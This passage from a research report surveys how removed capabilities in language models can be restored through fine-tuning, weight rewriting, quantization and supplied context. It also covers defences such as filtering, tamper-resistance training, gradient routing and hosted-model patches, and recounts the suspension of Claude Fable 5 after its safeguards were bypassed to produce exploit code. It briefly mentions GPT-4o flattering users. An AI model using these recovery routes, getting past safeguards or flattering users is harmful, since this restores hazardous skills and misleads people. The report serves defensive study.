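A gentler edit is less likely to damage other skills, but rounding may erase it when a developer saves the model in 16-bit precision. A common 16-bit format, bf16, keeps few digits, so saving rounds each weight to the nearest value the format can hold.

Take a weight of about 0.0123. It lies between 2⁻⁷ (0.0078) and 2⁻⁶ (0.0156), and in this range bf16 has 128 evenly spaced values. The spacing is

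2⁻⁷ / 128 = 2⁻¹⁴ ≈ 0.000061

The closest available value to 0.0123 is 202 × 2⁻¹⁴, or 0.012329. A change survives only if it moves the weight more than halfway to the next value, a distance of about 0.0000305. Suppose two training runs each take ten steps, and one run's steps are ten times as large as the other's.

| Total change during training | Weight at the end of training | Weight in the saved file |
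|---|---|---|
| None | 0.012329 | 0.012329 |
| +0.00001 | 0.012339 | 0.012329 |
| +0.0001 | 0.012429 | 0.012451 |

The small change disappears, while the larger one survives and grows slightly because the nearest available value is two spacings up. In general, rounding to bf16 erases any change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight, and a gentle edit may consist mostly of such changes.

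Rounding a model to 16 bits can weaken a removal. In Proud and Fram's first Perl runs with two unlearning methods, the edit lowered the probability of correct solutions, but the drop was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than in the models they had been training. A larger follow-up on removal was inconclusive. Rounding had a clearer effect on recovered skill. After the gentlest attack on a model that had lost Perl, 82% of the regained skill disappeared in the 16-bit version (the lower bound of the confidence interval was 51%). Almost all the gains from stronger attacks remained, so rounding does not protect a model. Some of the difference may come from the arithmetic used to run the model, which also changed in the 16-bit tests.

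Many users round a model's weights further, a step called quantization, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, treat quantization itself as a recovery attack. An edit designed to spare other skills changes each weight only slightly, so coarse rounding may give the original and edited models identical weights. A user could therefore restore the removed capability by accident when trying only to make the file smaller.

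The number of weight changes that survive rounding does not predict how a model will behave. In one set of models that Proud and Fram had fine-tuned to stop refusing, rounding erased 37% to 41% of the intended changes, but the number of compliant answers to 200 harmful requests changed by no more than eight. A developer therefore has to test the file that people will run, at the same precision.

### How far the Reflection results reach

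Proud and Fram also tried PISCES, which locates a capability before editing it and works by changing internal features associated with a concept such as Harry Potter. Models edited this way resisted attacks that restored the capability in most comparable RMU models. However, several models also resisted after the same type of edit to randomly chosen features. The resistance may therefore come from the type of edit rather than from finding the right features.

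They also erased the entries for 27 subjects from their smallest model's word lookup table. Recall of the related facts fell to 6%, and copying the missing entries from a similar model brought it back to 77–82%. The copied entries carry facts themselves, because they raised recall from 3% to 60% even in a model trained without data on those subjects. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the edited model had kept, but it does show that another developer's model can supply what an edit removed.

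The study's largest models had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Perl and capital cities appear all over the web, but a rare, hazardous skill may be harder to revive from eight examples, or easier to remove. Many experiments were exploratory, and some used the same problems both to choose an edit and to judge it.

Even so, the recoveries matter, because a single one refutes a claim of closure. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning applied to a finished model is not currently enough, on its own, to show that an open-weight release is safe. The experiments support that conclusion for the methods tested, which did not include some newer methods that seem to last longer.

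### Methods that claim more durable removal

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, propose an explanation for why relearning is so quick, and a method based on it. They recorded a model's activations on the forget set and looked for the directions along which they varied most between texts. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones for the rest. Ordinary unlearning mainly changed the activations along the dominant directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along the minor directions.

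Using a simplified model of training, they derived how much of an edit an attacker reverses along direction k:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. Suppose a dominant direction has 100 times the variance of a minor one. When an attacker has reversed 90% of the edit along the dominant direction, c·σ²·T is 2.3 for that direction but only 0.023 for the minor one, so the attacker has reversed only about 2% of the edit along the minor direction. Reaching 90% there would take 100 times as many steps. Dominant directions recover quickly because many texts share them, so almost any related text pushes the model back along them.

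Xiao and colleagues' method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before computing the loss, so the edit has to work mainly through the minor directions. To test it, they split the hazardous questions into two groups with little information in common. They removed the knowledge needed for both groups from Llama-3.1-8B, retrained the model on the larger group, and measured how much knowledge of the smaller group returned. The table gives the percentage of smaller-group questions answered correctly. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology.

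| Method | Cybersecurity, after the edit | Cybersecurity, after relearning | Biology, after the edit | Biology, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of one part of each layer away from their original direction. CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an earlier technique, filters widely shared directions out of each weight update. With all three combined, the biology score stayed close to the guessing level even after relearning, and the MMLU score fell by less than one point from its original 65.1%.

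CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Adding MCU to RMU without CIR lowered the cybersecurity score after relearning by less than one point. Still, the combined method did far better than the edits that Proud and Fram tested. Adding MCU also helped on two other models of similar size.

Xiao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or quantization, and they measured multiple-choice answers rather than working skills. RMU held up in its developers' own jailbreak test before outside researchers found ways around it, and MCU has not yet passed such a test.

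Another approach is to slow relearning. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) train a model to have an almost flat loss on harmful material around the released weights, so the first steps of an attacker's training achieve little. They report that this helps unlearned models resist relearning. The method is part of a wider effort to train tamper resistance into models before release.

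### Facts that follow from other facts

All these attacks target knowledge that an edit left behind. But an edit can erase a fact completely and still leave the model able to deduce it from other facts. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define this problem using deductive closure, a term from logic unrelated to closing off a capability. The deductive closure of a set of facts K under a set of rules R, written Ω(K, R), is K plus everything that follows from it under those rules.

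One of their examples is a family of three, about whom a model knows these facts:

- Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.
- Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.
- Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.

Suppose Camila asks a developer to delete the fact that Wyatt is her child, and the developer removes only that fact. The model still retains the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier and that Wyatt's father is Xavier, along with the rule that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. Together these imply the deleted fact, so it is still in the deductive closure of what the model retains. The rule can be wrong because it ignores stepchildren, but a guess that is usually right still reveals something about Camila and Wyatt.

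The developer has to remove one of the other two facts as well. If Wyatt's father goes, only the marriage is left, and the rule no longer applies. Removing the marriage would also work, unless the model separately knows that Xavier's wife is Camila, from which the marriage follows. In general, if an edit removes the set of facts U, it deeply unlearns a fact k when

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U is everything the model still knows. A deletion is superficial if the fact itself is gone but remains in that closure.

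Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules, and trained four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on the facts. They chose 55 facts and tried to delete each one separately with four unlearning methods. They scored each attempt on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of the facts needing removal that the method removed. If more than one smallest set of removals would be sufficient, recall is measured against the set the method came closest to removing. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept.

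No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7b came closest. With recall at 0.8 or above, its accuracy was 0.77, so deleting one fact also erased nearly a quarter of everything else the model had learned about these people, or around 160 facts. Gradient ascent could delete the target fact alone with little damage. Deep deletion was harder because it also had to remove supporting facts, and could require deleting more than ten facts. Three of the four methods did better on the larger models, perhaps because larger models represent the links between facts better.

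Real-world facts are rarely linked by exact rules, but a deleted fact can sometimes still be inferred from related ones. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that no longer outputs the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. The model may still contain the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Wei and colleagues collected such related facts from edited models, along with the models' confidence in each, and had a stronger language model judge whether the deleted fact followed from them. Standard tests, which check only for the deleted fact, overestimated how well the unlearning had worked. Even low-confidence related facts helped the judge.

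Whether a model can still recover a deleted fact also depends on the type of reasoning a question requires. Qian and colleagues wrote questions that reach a deleted fact by six routes, including a chain of facts, elimination of alternatives, and working backwards from a consequence that is false. For example, if the deleted fact is that a man called Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, a question might ask on which continent he held citizenship. They measured forgetting as the share of the original accuracy that the edit removed. For Llama-3.1-8B edited with NPO, this was 72% on direct questions but only 27% on questions that required working backwards. For the larger Qwen3-32B, it was 59% on direct questions and 16% on questions that required elimination. Other editing methods were weakest on different routes, so a test that covers only one or two routes can miss the one that recovers the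 most.

A developer can respond by deleting the supporting facts as well. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried this on two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using 100 facts from the Harry Potter books. For each fact, they searched the model for chains of other facts that imply it. They then compared three edits: deleting the target facts alone, deleting every supporting fact they had found, and deleting a minimum cut, which is the smallest set of facts that breaks every chain.

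The table gives their results for NPO on Gemma4-31B. The first column shows how thoroughly the edit broke the chains, from 0 for no effect to 1 for complete success. The second is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same, and the last is the score on a test of general reasoning.

| Facts deleted | Chains broken | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
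| Targets only | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Targets and a minimum cut | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Deleting every supporting fact made the model useless. The minimum cut preserved most of the model's usefulness but left many chains at least partly intact. Results were better on Qwen3.5-27B, where NPO with a minimum cut scored 0.93 for broken chains and deleting every supporting fact did not ruin the model. The score for broken chains also fell as the number of targets grew, from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen. Wang and colleagues suspect that their search missed more of the chains for the additional targets.

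Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, found similarly partial removal in a much smaller model, GPT-2 Medium. They extended the deletion to training examples that resembled or supported the targeted ones. On TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, the share of test prompts that still drew out the deleted answer fell from about 93% to 47%.

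Dangerous skills are even harder to remove this way. Someone can write down the 48 rules of a family tree, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a model might combine general programming, knowledge of networks and persistence in debugging to break into computers. If the developer wants to keep those component skills because they are useful, there may be no acceptable way to remove the dangerous one.

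### When later edits bring a fact back

Developers keep changing models after removing a capability, and these changes can unintentionally undo part of the removal. Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, tested this with AI Engram, a method that calculates each removal directly instead of training the model repeatedly. Schessl first erased the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then the location of the Colosseum, and then the fact that the pancreas makes insulin. After each edit, Schessl measured, in nats, how unlikely the model was to give the right answer about the Eiffel Tower.

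In Qwen2-0.5B, the figure was 0.05 nats before any edit, a probability of about 95%. Erasing the fact raised it to 8.91 nats, or roughly 1 in 7,400. The Colosseum edit lowered it to 5.21, and the insulin edit to 4.85, or roughly 1 in 130. That made the answer almost 60 times as likely as it was just after its removal, although neither later edit concerned the Eiffel Tower. In Qwen3-0.6B, the insulin edit lowered the figure from 13.20 to 9.88. The third model, TinyLlama, showed hardly any effect, but it had barely learned the fact in the first place.

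The order of edits also mattered. In Qwen3-0.6B, Schessl erased the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre in both orders and then checked the Colosseum, which neither edit targeted. The model gave the right answer a probability of about 43% after one order and about 0.15% after the other. Two developers who make the same edits in a different order can therefore end up with models that have lost different things.

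This small study by one person tested six facts with one editing method on models of at most 1.1 billion parameters. Schessl ran each sequence once and reports no margin of error. The erased fact's probability also stayed below 1%, so a model would rarely give the right answer in ordinary use. The study does not show that a routine update would revive a dangerous skill in a large model.

A single check after a removal is not enough to rely on, because it applies only to the weights as they were that day. Any later change, such as fixing another fault or more fine-tuning, produces weights that nobody has tested. Schessl recommends repeating the test after every edit. A company that hosts its own model can do this before each update goes live. Once people have downloaded the weights, they make their own edits, and the developer usually has no way of knowing which edited versions to test.

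## Can a model be made before release so that the capability is hard to restore?

The edits described so far start with a model that already has the capability. A developer that expects a subject to be dangerous can act before releasing the weights. The developer can leave the subject out of the training text, train the model against simulated attacks, or steer what the model learns about the subject into weights that can be deleted later. An attacker can still teach the model the subject after release, so these methods can only make that slower and more expensive.

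### Leaving dangerous text out of training

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a large collection of text. Data filtering removes documents about a chosen subject from that collection before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well filtering protects a model whose weights are public. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full collection and others on filtered versions. All the models had the same design and were trained on 550 billion tokens, so any consistent difference in their knowledge should come from the filtering.

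The filter targeted the biology knowledge that the WMDP benchmark tests, and it had two stages. First, a simple program searched each document for 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from papers on sensitive biology. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier then scored the rest and rejected those it rated likely to contain the target knowledge. In tests, the word search caught 98% of the sensitive documents, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The list included terms that are common in harmless documents, such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

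O'Brien and colleagues compared two settings. The strong filter deleted everything that the word search flagged, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter used the classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that were harmless, and deleted only 5% there. Filtering added only 0.61% to the computing needed for training, or 0.83% when the classifier also checked the main stage. But a developer who decides to filter only after training has to train the whole model again, which takes about 15,600 hours on a single high-end AI chip (a GPU) even for a model this small.

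The biology tests were stricter than the original benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions because three other language models had all answered them correctly from the options alone, without seeing the question. They also made a completion test, which measures the probability the model assigns to each option without showing it the options side by side. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score about 25%. Circuit breaking, like RMU, edits a finished model to divert its activations on harmful text.

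| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, completion | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 |

The filters lowered completion scores to about chance. On multiple choice, they removed only half or slightly less of the model's margin over chance, and circuit breaking removed more. General scores hardly changed. However, O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their separate score for harmless biology, so that score does not measure how much ordinary virology the filtered models lost.

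Filtering resisted attack much better than circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models' biology scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's, while safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

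This is far more than the eight examples that revived Perl in Proud and Fram's shallow edits, but the attack still took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, roughly 0.2% of the GPU time used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get than compute, since experts would have to collect it.

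A filter also can't control what users put in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from paper abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such text, so it complements filtering. No combination of the two withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

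### Missing information and the speed of relearning

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) showed that teaching a model something it never learned does not necessarily take a long time. The case for filtering seems to rest on the common-sense assumption that it does, because an attacker has to teach the model from the beginning. The paper measures information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity gives no help in predicting another.

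Their simplest example is a model with one parameter, a. The input x is either +1 or −1, and the right answer y always equals x. The model's output and its loss are

output = a·x

loss = ½(a·x − y)² = ½(a − 1)²

The developer releases the model with a = 0. The output is then 0 for every input, so it contains no information about the right answer. The developer may also have filtered perfectly, so that no example of the task ever influenced a. An attacker then takes one ordinary training step. The slope of the loss is a − 1, which is −1 at a = 0, so a step of size 1 changes a to 0 − (−1) = 1. The loss is now zero, and the model gets every answer right.

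Recovery is this fast because the input contains all the information the task needs, and the model lacks only the connection from input to output. A guarantee based only on missing information would also apply to this model, so it cannot rule out a one-step attack.

Two models can also behave identically at release and then learn at very different speeds, because the speed of an attack depends on how the weights represent the function as well as on the function itself. Suppose the output is a·b·x. If a = 0, the output is always 0, whatever the value of b. With b = 1, one step of training again solves the task. With b = 0, the slope is zero for both parameters, so gradient descent never changes them.

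Rosati and colleagues tested this on two of the *Deep Ignorance* models. On the download page for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the developers had invited others to look for cases where filtering is less resistant to tampering than it seemed. Rosati and colleagues rewrote each model's weights in a way that left its outputs unchanged, then trained the original and rewritten versions on WMDP biology questions.

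| Model | Median updates to reach 60% on the training questions | Score on other questions after 293 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten | 225 | 42.7% |
| Strong filter, as released | 150 | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, rewritten | 125 | 54.0% |

As released, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. After rewriting, it did as well as the unfiltered model on the training questions. A different rewriting slowed the unfiltered model so much that it appeared more resistant than the filtered one, although no biology had been removed from its training data.

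In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the original resistance results "simply artifacts" of how the weights represent the model, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. They tried one type of attack, with three runs per version and a budget of 293 updates, and tested the results on only 100 questions. The attack trained the model on benchmark questions, which may partly teach it how to answer such questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for up to 10,000 steps. The attack also used the simplest form of gradient descent, and Rosati and colleagues note that other training algorithms need their own analysis.

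An attacker would also choose whichever version of a model learns fastest. Rosati and colleagues did not look for a faster version of the unfiltered model, yet the original still finished six points ahead of the faster filtered model on new questions. Three runs and 100 questions are too few to settle whether that gap is real, so the experiment leaves open whether filtering slows a determined attacker. Rosati and colleagues limit this result to "these runs and budget" and say that filtering can still be useful. But a developer can no longer argue that a model will be slow to relearn a subject simply because it never saw the subject. The developer has to measure how fast the model relearns, and a fair measurement has to include attackers who rewrite the weights first.

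Around the same time, O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, became more sceptical of filtering. O'Brien (2026) wrote on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight safety and that the paper may have given "a too rosy picture". O'Brien cited the two weaknesses that the paper had already reported, fine-tuning and text supplied in the prompt, and did not discuss the rewriting result. In 2025, O'Brien had played these weaknesses down, reasoning that an attacker who could search for the information would gain little from a model. By autumn 2026, AI agents were running O'Brien's own experiments around the clock, which showed how much a model can help someone who already knows the subject.

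### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

A model trained on filtered text may still learn some of the filtered subject from what remains. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses part of the removed text to push the model away from the subject while it learns everything else. Glarou and Jaggi chose medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters. They first used a classifier to remove the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they applied one step of gradient ascent on the most medical part of the removed text.

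Gradient ascent made finished models collapse in Zhang and colleagues' tests. It did little general damage in Glarou and Jaggi's training, probably because the ordinary training steps in between could repair it. They then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a biomedical database, and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table covers their smallest and largest models.

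| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with suppression | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

The advantage of suppression over filtering grew from 3 times to 20 times as the models got larger. If the trend continues, developers of much larger models might benefit even more. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining text.

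Filtering alone failed here after 0.1 million tokens of training, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models had not caught up after 305 million. But this experiment tested how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve as it learns their vocabulary and style, while *Deep Ignorance* used exam questions, which require particular facts. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also much larger. A claim that a filtered model "resists" a given number of training tokens therefore means little unless the developer also says which test it used.

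### Training against simulated tampering

Another approach works on a model that has finished pretraining and makes further training on the dangerous subject less effective. The best-known method, TAR, was the work of Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues in 2024. The developer first edits the model to suppress the dangerous knowledge, and then repeats these steps many times:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on dangerous text, as an attacker would.
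2. Measure how much of the capability has come back in the copy.
3. Work out which change to the original weights would make the same attack less successful.
4. Make that change, together with one that protects ordinary abilities, and discard the copy.

Over many rounds, this minimises

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which for hazardous knowledge is low when the attacked copy still makes near-random predictions about dangerous text. L_retain measures the damage to ordinary abilities, and the two λ values set the balance between the two losses. Unlike an ordinary unlearning method, which would score θ itself, TAR scores the weights an attacker could produce from θ.

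TAR takes a lot of compute because every update includes a whole simulated attack. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison for that reason and because it is delicate to run. They also cite earlier tests in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. That damage is consistent with the widespread losses that RippleBench found. TAR also trains the model only against attacks the developer has thought of. Rosati and colleagues cite tests from 2026 in which defences against fine-tuning held up poorly once attackers adapted to them.

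In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind WMDP, try to prepare a model so that later fine-tuning cannot teach it a forbidden subject, even one it never knew. Their definition of this "preemptive unlearning" is close to the criterion for closure but weaker, because it doesn't count attacks that succeed by wrecking the rest of the model. An attacker who wants one narrow skill might accept that damage.

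Li, Wang and colleagues use the fact that many units in a neural network pass on positive inputs but output almost nothing when the input is negative. If the input is far below zero, changing it slightly makes almost no difference to the output. Training uses such differences to adjust the weights, so it has almost nothing to use there. The researchers first fine-tune a copy of the model on sample text about the forbidden subject and note which units respond most. They then discard the copy and train the original model so that these units receive strongly negative inputs whenever the text concerns that subject.

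In an early experiment on a model with 2 billion parameters, the units that changed most on the sample text also tended to change most when the model learned other facts about the same subject. Blocking all learning through the top 10% of these units in each layer reduced what the model learned by 24%. The units therefore matter, but about three-quarters of the learning took place elsewhere. The complete method resisted fine-tuning better than ordinary unlearning on both WMDP and TOFU.

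### Confining a subject to removable weights

Filtering produces one model that lacks the subject for everyone. A developer who also wants a full version for approved virologists would have to train a second model, and a third for security professionals. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to avoid this by training a model to store the subject in a known part of its weights. The developer labels the training text by subject and reserves some of the weights for the dangerous one. When the model trains on text with that label, a mask blocks most changes outside the reserved weights. Deleting the reserved weights after training should then remove most of what the model learned about the subject.

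The original masks interfered with training and let some of the subject leak into other weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduced a variant, selective gradient masking, that computes the changes to all the weights normally, then discards those that would store the subject outside the weights meant for it. This blocks leaks that the first version missed and wastes less computing.

The latest version is GRAM, from the company AE Studio and researchers at Anthropic. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small extra module for each dangerous subject to every layer of the network, next to a much larger core. The output of this part of the layer is the sum

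h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the input, E₁ is the core, and each other Eᵢ is the module for one subject. The switch mᵢ is 1 if a module is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module both help to predict the text. The module always learns from the result, while the core learns from it only some of the time. On general text, the core always learns, and a random module is sometimes switched on so that the core gets used to working with or without it. After training, the developer can choose any combination of modules. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

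Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text, plus small amounts on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did, and barely reduced general performance. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five versions they compared. When they fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens of a removed subject, GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering, while an ordinary unlearning method lost most of its effect. The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used about 600 times as much text, so GRAM's test was much easier.

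GRAM did better than filtering when Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training text. They scored each model by its compute ratio, the share of its training that an ordinary model needs to reach the same level on a subject. A lower ratio on a removed subject means better removal. GRAM's ratio was 0.60 and filtering's was 0.85. With filtering, unlabelled virology papers stay in the general text, so the model learns from them. In GRAM, the virology module has already specialised, and it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. This matters because no classifier labels trillions of tokens correctly. Still, a model with a ratio of 0.60 knows a good deal about the removed subject.

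GRAM performed about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods suppressed the removed subjects more strongly as the models grew. All these results measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can carry out a task. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in any production model.

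A developer could publish the core and keep the modules on its own servers. People who download the core would have to rebuild the missing subject, but anyone who stole all the weights would get the subject too.

### Separable and entangled subjects

Filtering and gradient routing both require the developer to sort text by subject, and some subjects are much easier to sort than others. Detailed virology appears mostly in specialised papers full of words that are rare elsewhere, so searching for those words finds nearly all of it. Using it also requires precise facts that a model is unlikely to guess. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for knowledge of this kind, which comes from a small share of the training text. It has worked less well against toxic language, which a model can produce without special facts. Casper and colleagues report that, even in science, filtering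 whole fields has produced durable safeguards but filtering narrower topics has not, and that one version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss.

Hacking is much harder to separate from general programming ability, because most of the skill is ordinary code comprehension. Filtering out everything a model could learn it from would produce a poor programmer, while filtering out only texts about attacks would leave a model that reads code well, understands memory and networks, and can debug. As in the one-parameter example, that model would already have most of what the task needs and might learn the rest quickly. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, though the Chinese company Moonshot has already said it filtered data to curb hacking in one of its Kimi models.

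The GRAM experiments do not settle the question, although cybersecurity was one of their four subjects. The security texts were academic papers, and the test measured how well the model predicted the text of similar papers. A model could do badly on that test and still find a flaw in a program. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate a dangerous capability from useful ones when they overlap heavily.

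*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) studies the effect of such overlap directly. It trains six models on Wikipedia, using selective gradient masking to keep biology separate from other subjects for a share of the training steps that ranges from none to all. It reports that unlearning does more collateral damage when a model's representations of the subjects overlap. A developer might therefore make a later edit safer by keeping subjects separate during pretraining, even if it does not yet plan to delete anything.

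That would help only with subjects that the developer thought to separate. The developer has to choose a filter's list of terms or a module's labelled text before the most expensive stage of training begins. Casper and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether a dangerous capability can arise entirely from documents that passed a filter. If testers find such a capability after pretraining, the developer has to edit the finished model or train a new one.

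## How well can a hosted model be patched?

A company that hosts its own model can patch the service around it instead of editing or retraining the model. A patch can take effect quickly, and the host can reverse it if it goes wrong. But it provides closure only while it stops every prompt that an outsider could feasibly try.

### The host's tools

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out what a host can do when it discovers a danger after release. The paper groups the options into five categories, based on how security teams respond to computer break-ins. (This O'Brien is not the first author of *Deep Ignorance*.)

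| Correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block certain people or groups, or serve only an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour, or the number of applications built on the model |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can take in at once, switch off fine-tuning, or try to train the capability away |
| Limits on uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or cut off tools such as web browsing |
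| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut its power, or destroy it |

A host can combine these measures. In one imagined case, a company raises its hourly prompt limit, and someone uses the extra capacity to run AI agents that destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In another imagined case, attackers use a leaked model to write jailbreaks for a hosted one faster than its owner can patch them. The owner considers serving only approved customers, but the attackers could break into those accounts, so it withdraws the model completely.

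*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that places a short block of learned numbers, equivalent to 50 extra tokens, in front of every request. Training adjusts only this block, first so that the model imitates a safer model's answers, and then so that it prefers them to its own original ones. For Llama-2-7B, the block amounts to 0.003% of the model's size. In tests on toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests, patched models came close to the safer models they imitated. A host can add or remove the block at any time.

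Withdrawing a hosted model is the surest of these measures and the most disruptive. O'Brien, Ee and Williams warn that it can break customers' applications, which could lead to deaths in some industries, and can drive customers to less careful competitors. They advise developers to agree on possible restrictions with customers in advance and to prepare fallback systems. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either.

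OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 was much simpler. On April 25, OpenAI released a version that flattered users, and three days later it began restoring the previous one. The company knew how the older version behaved because it had already been in public use, and the fault had arrived with the update. A rollback cannot fix a fault that the older version shares. If the problem is a dangerous new ability, a rollback also removes all the new version's other improvements.

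### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had no equally capable older version to restore when the US government objected to Claude Fable 5. The company released the model on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that pass risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Before the launch, outsiders in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic wrote at launch that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly.

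This account of the next few days relies partly on unnamed sources from both sides, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected. On June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a way past the safeguards. Its researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and the model had written code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

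On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control directive. *美国“前沿模型武器化”思路“昭然若揭”* (Dong, 2026), a Chinese-language report based on Bloomberg's copy of the directive, says that Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to the two models, wherever that person was, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The directive cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why they applied. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the US had never before used export controls to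 halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

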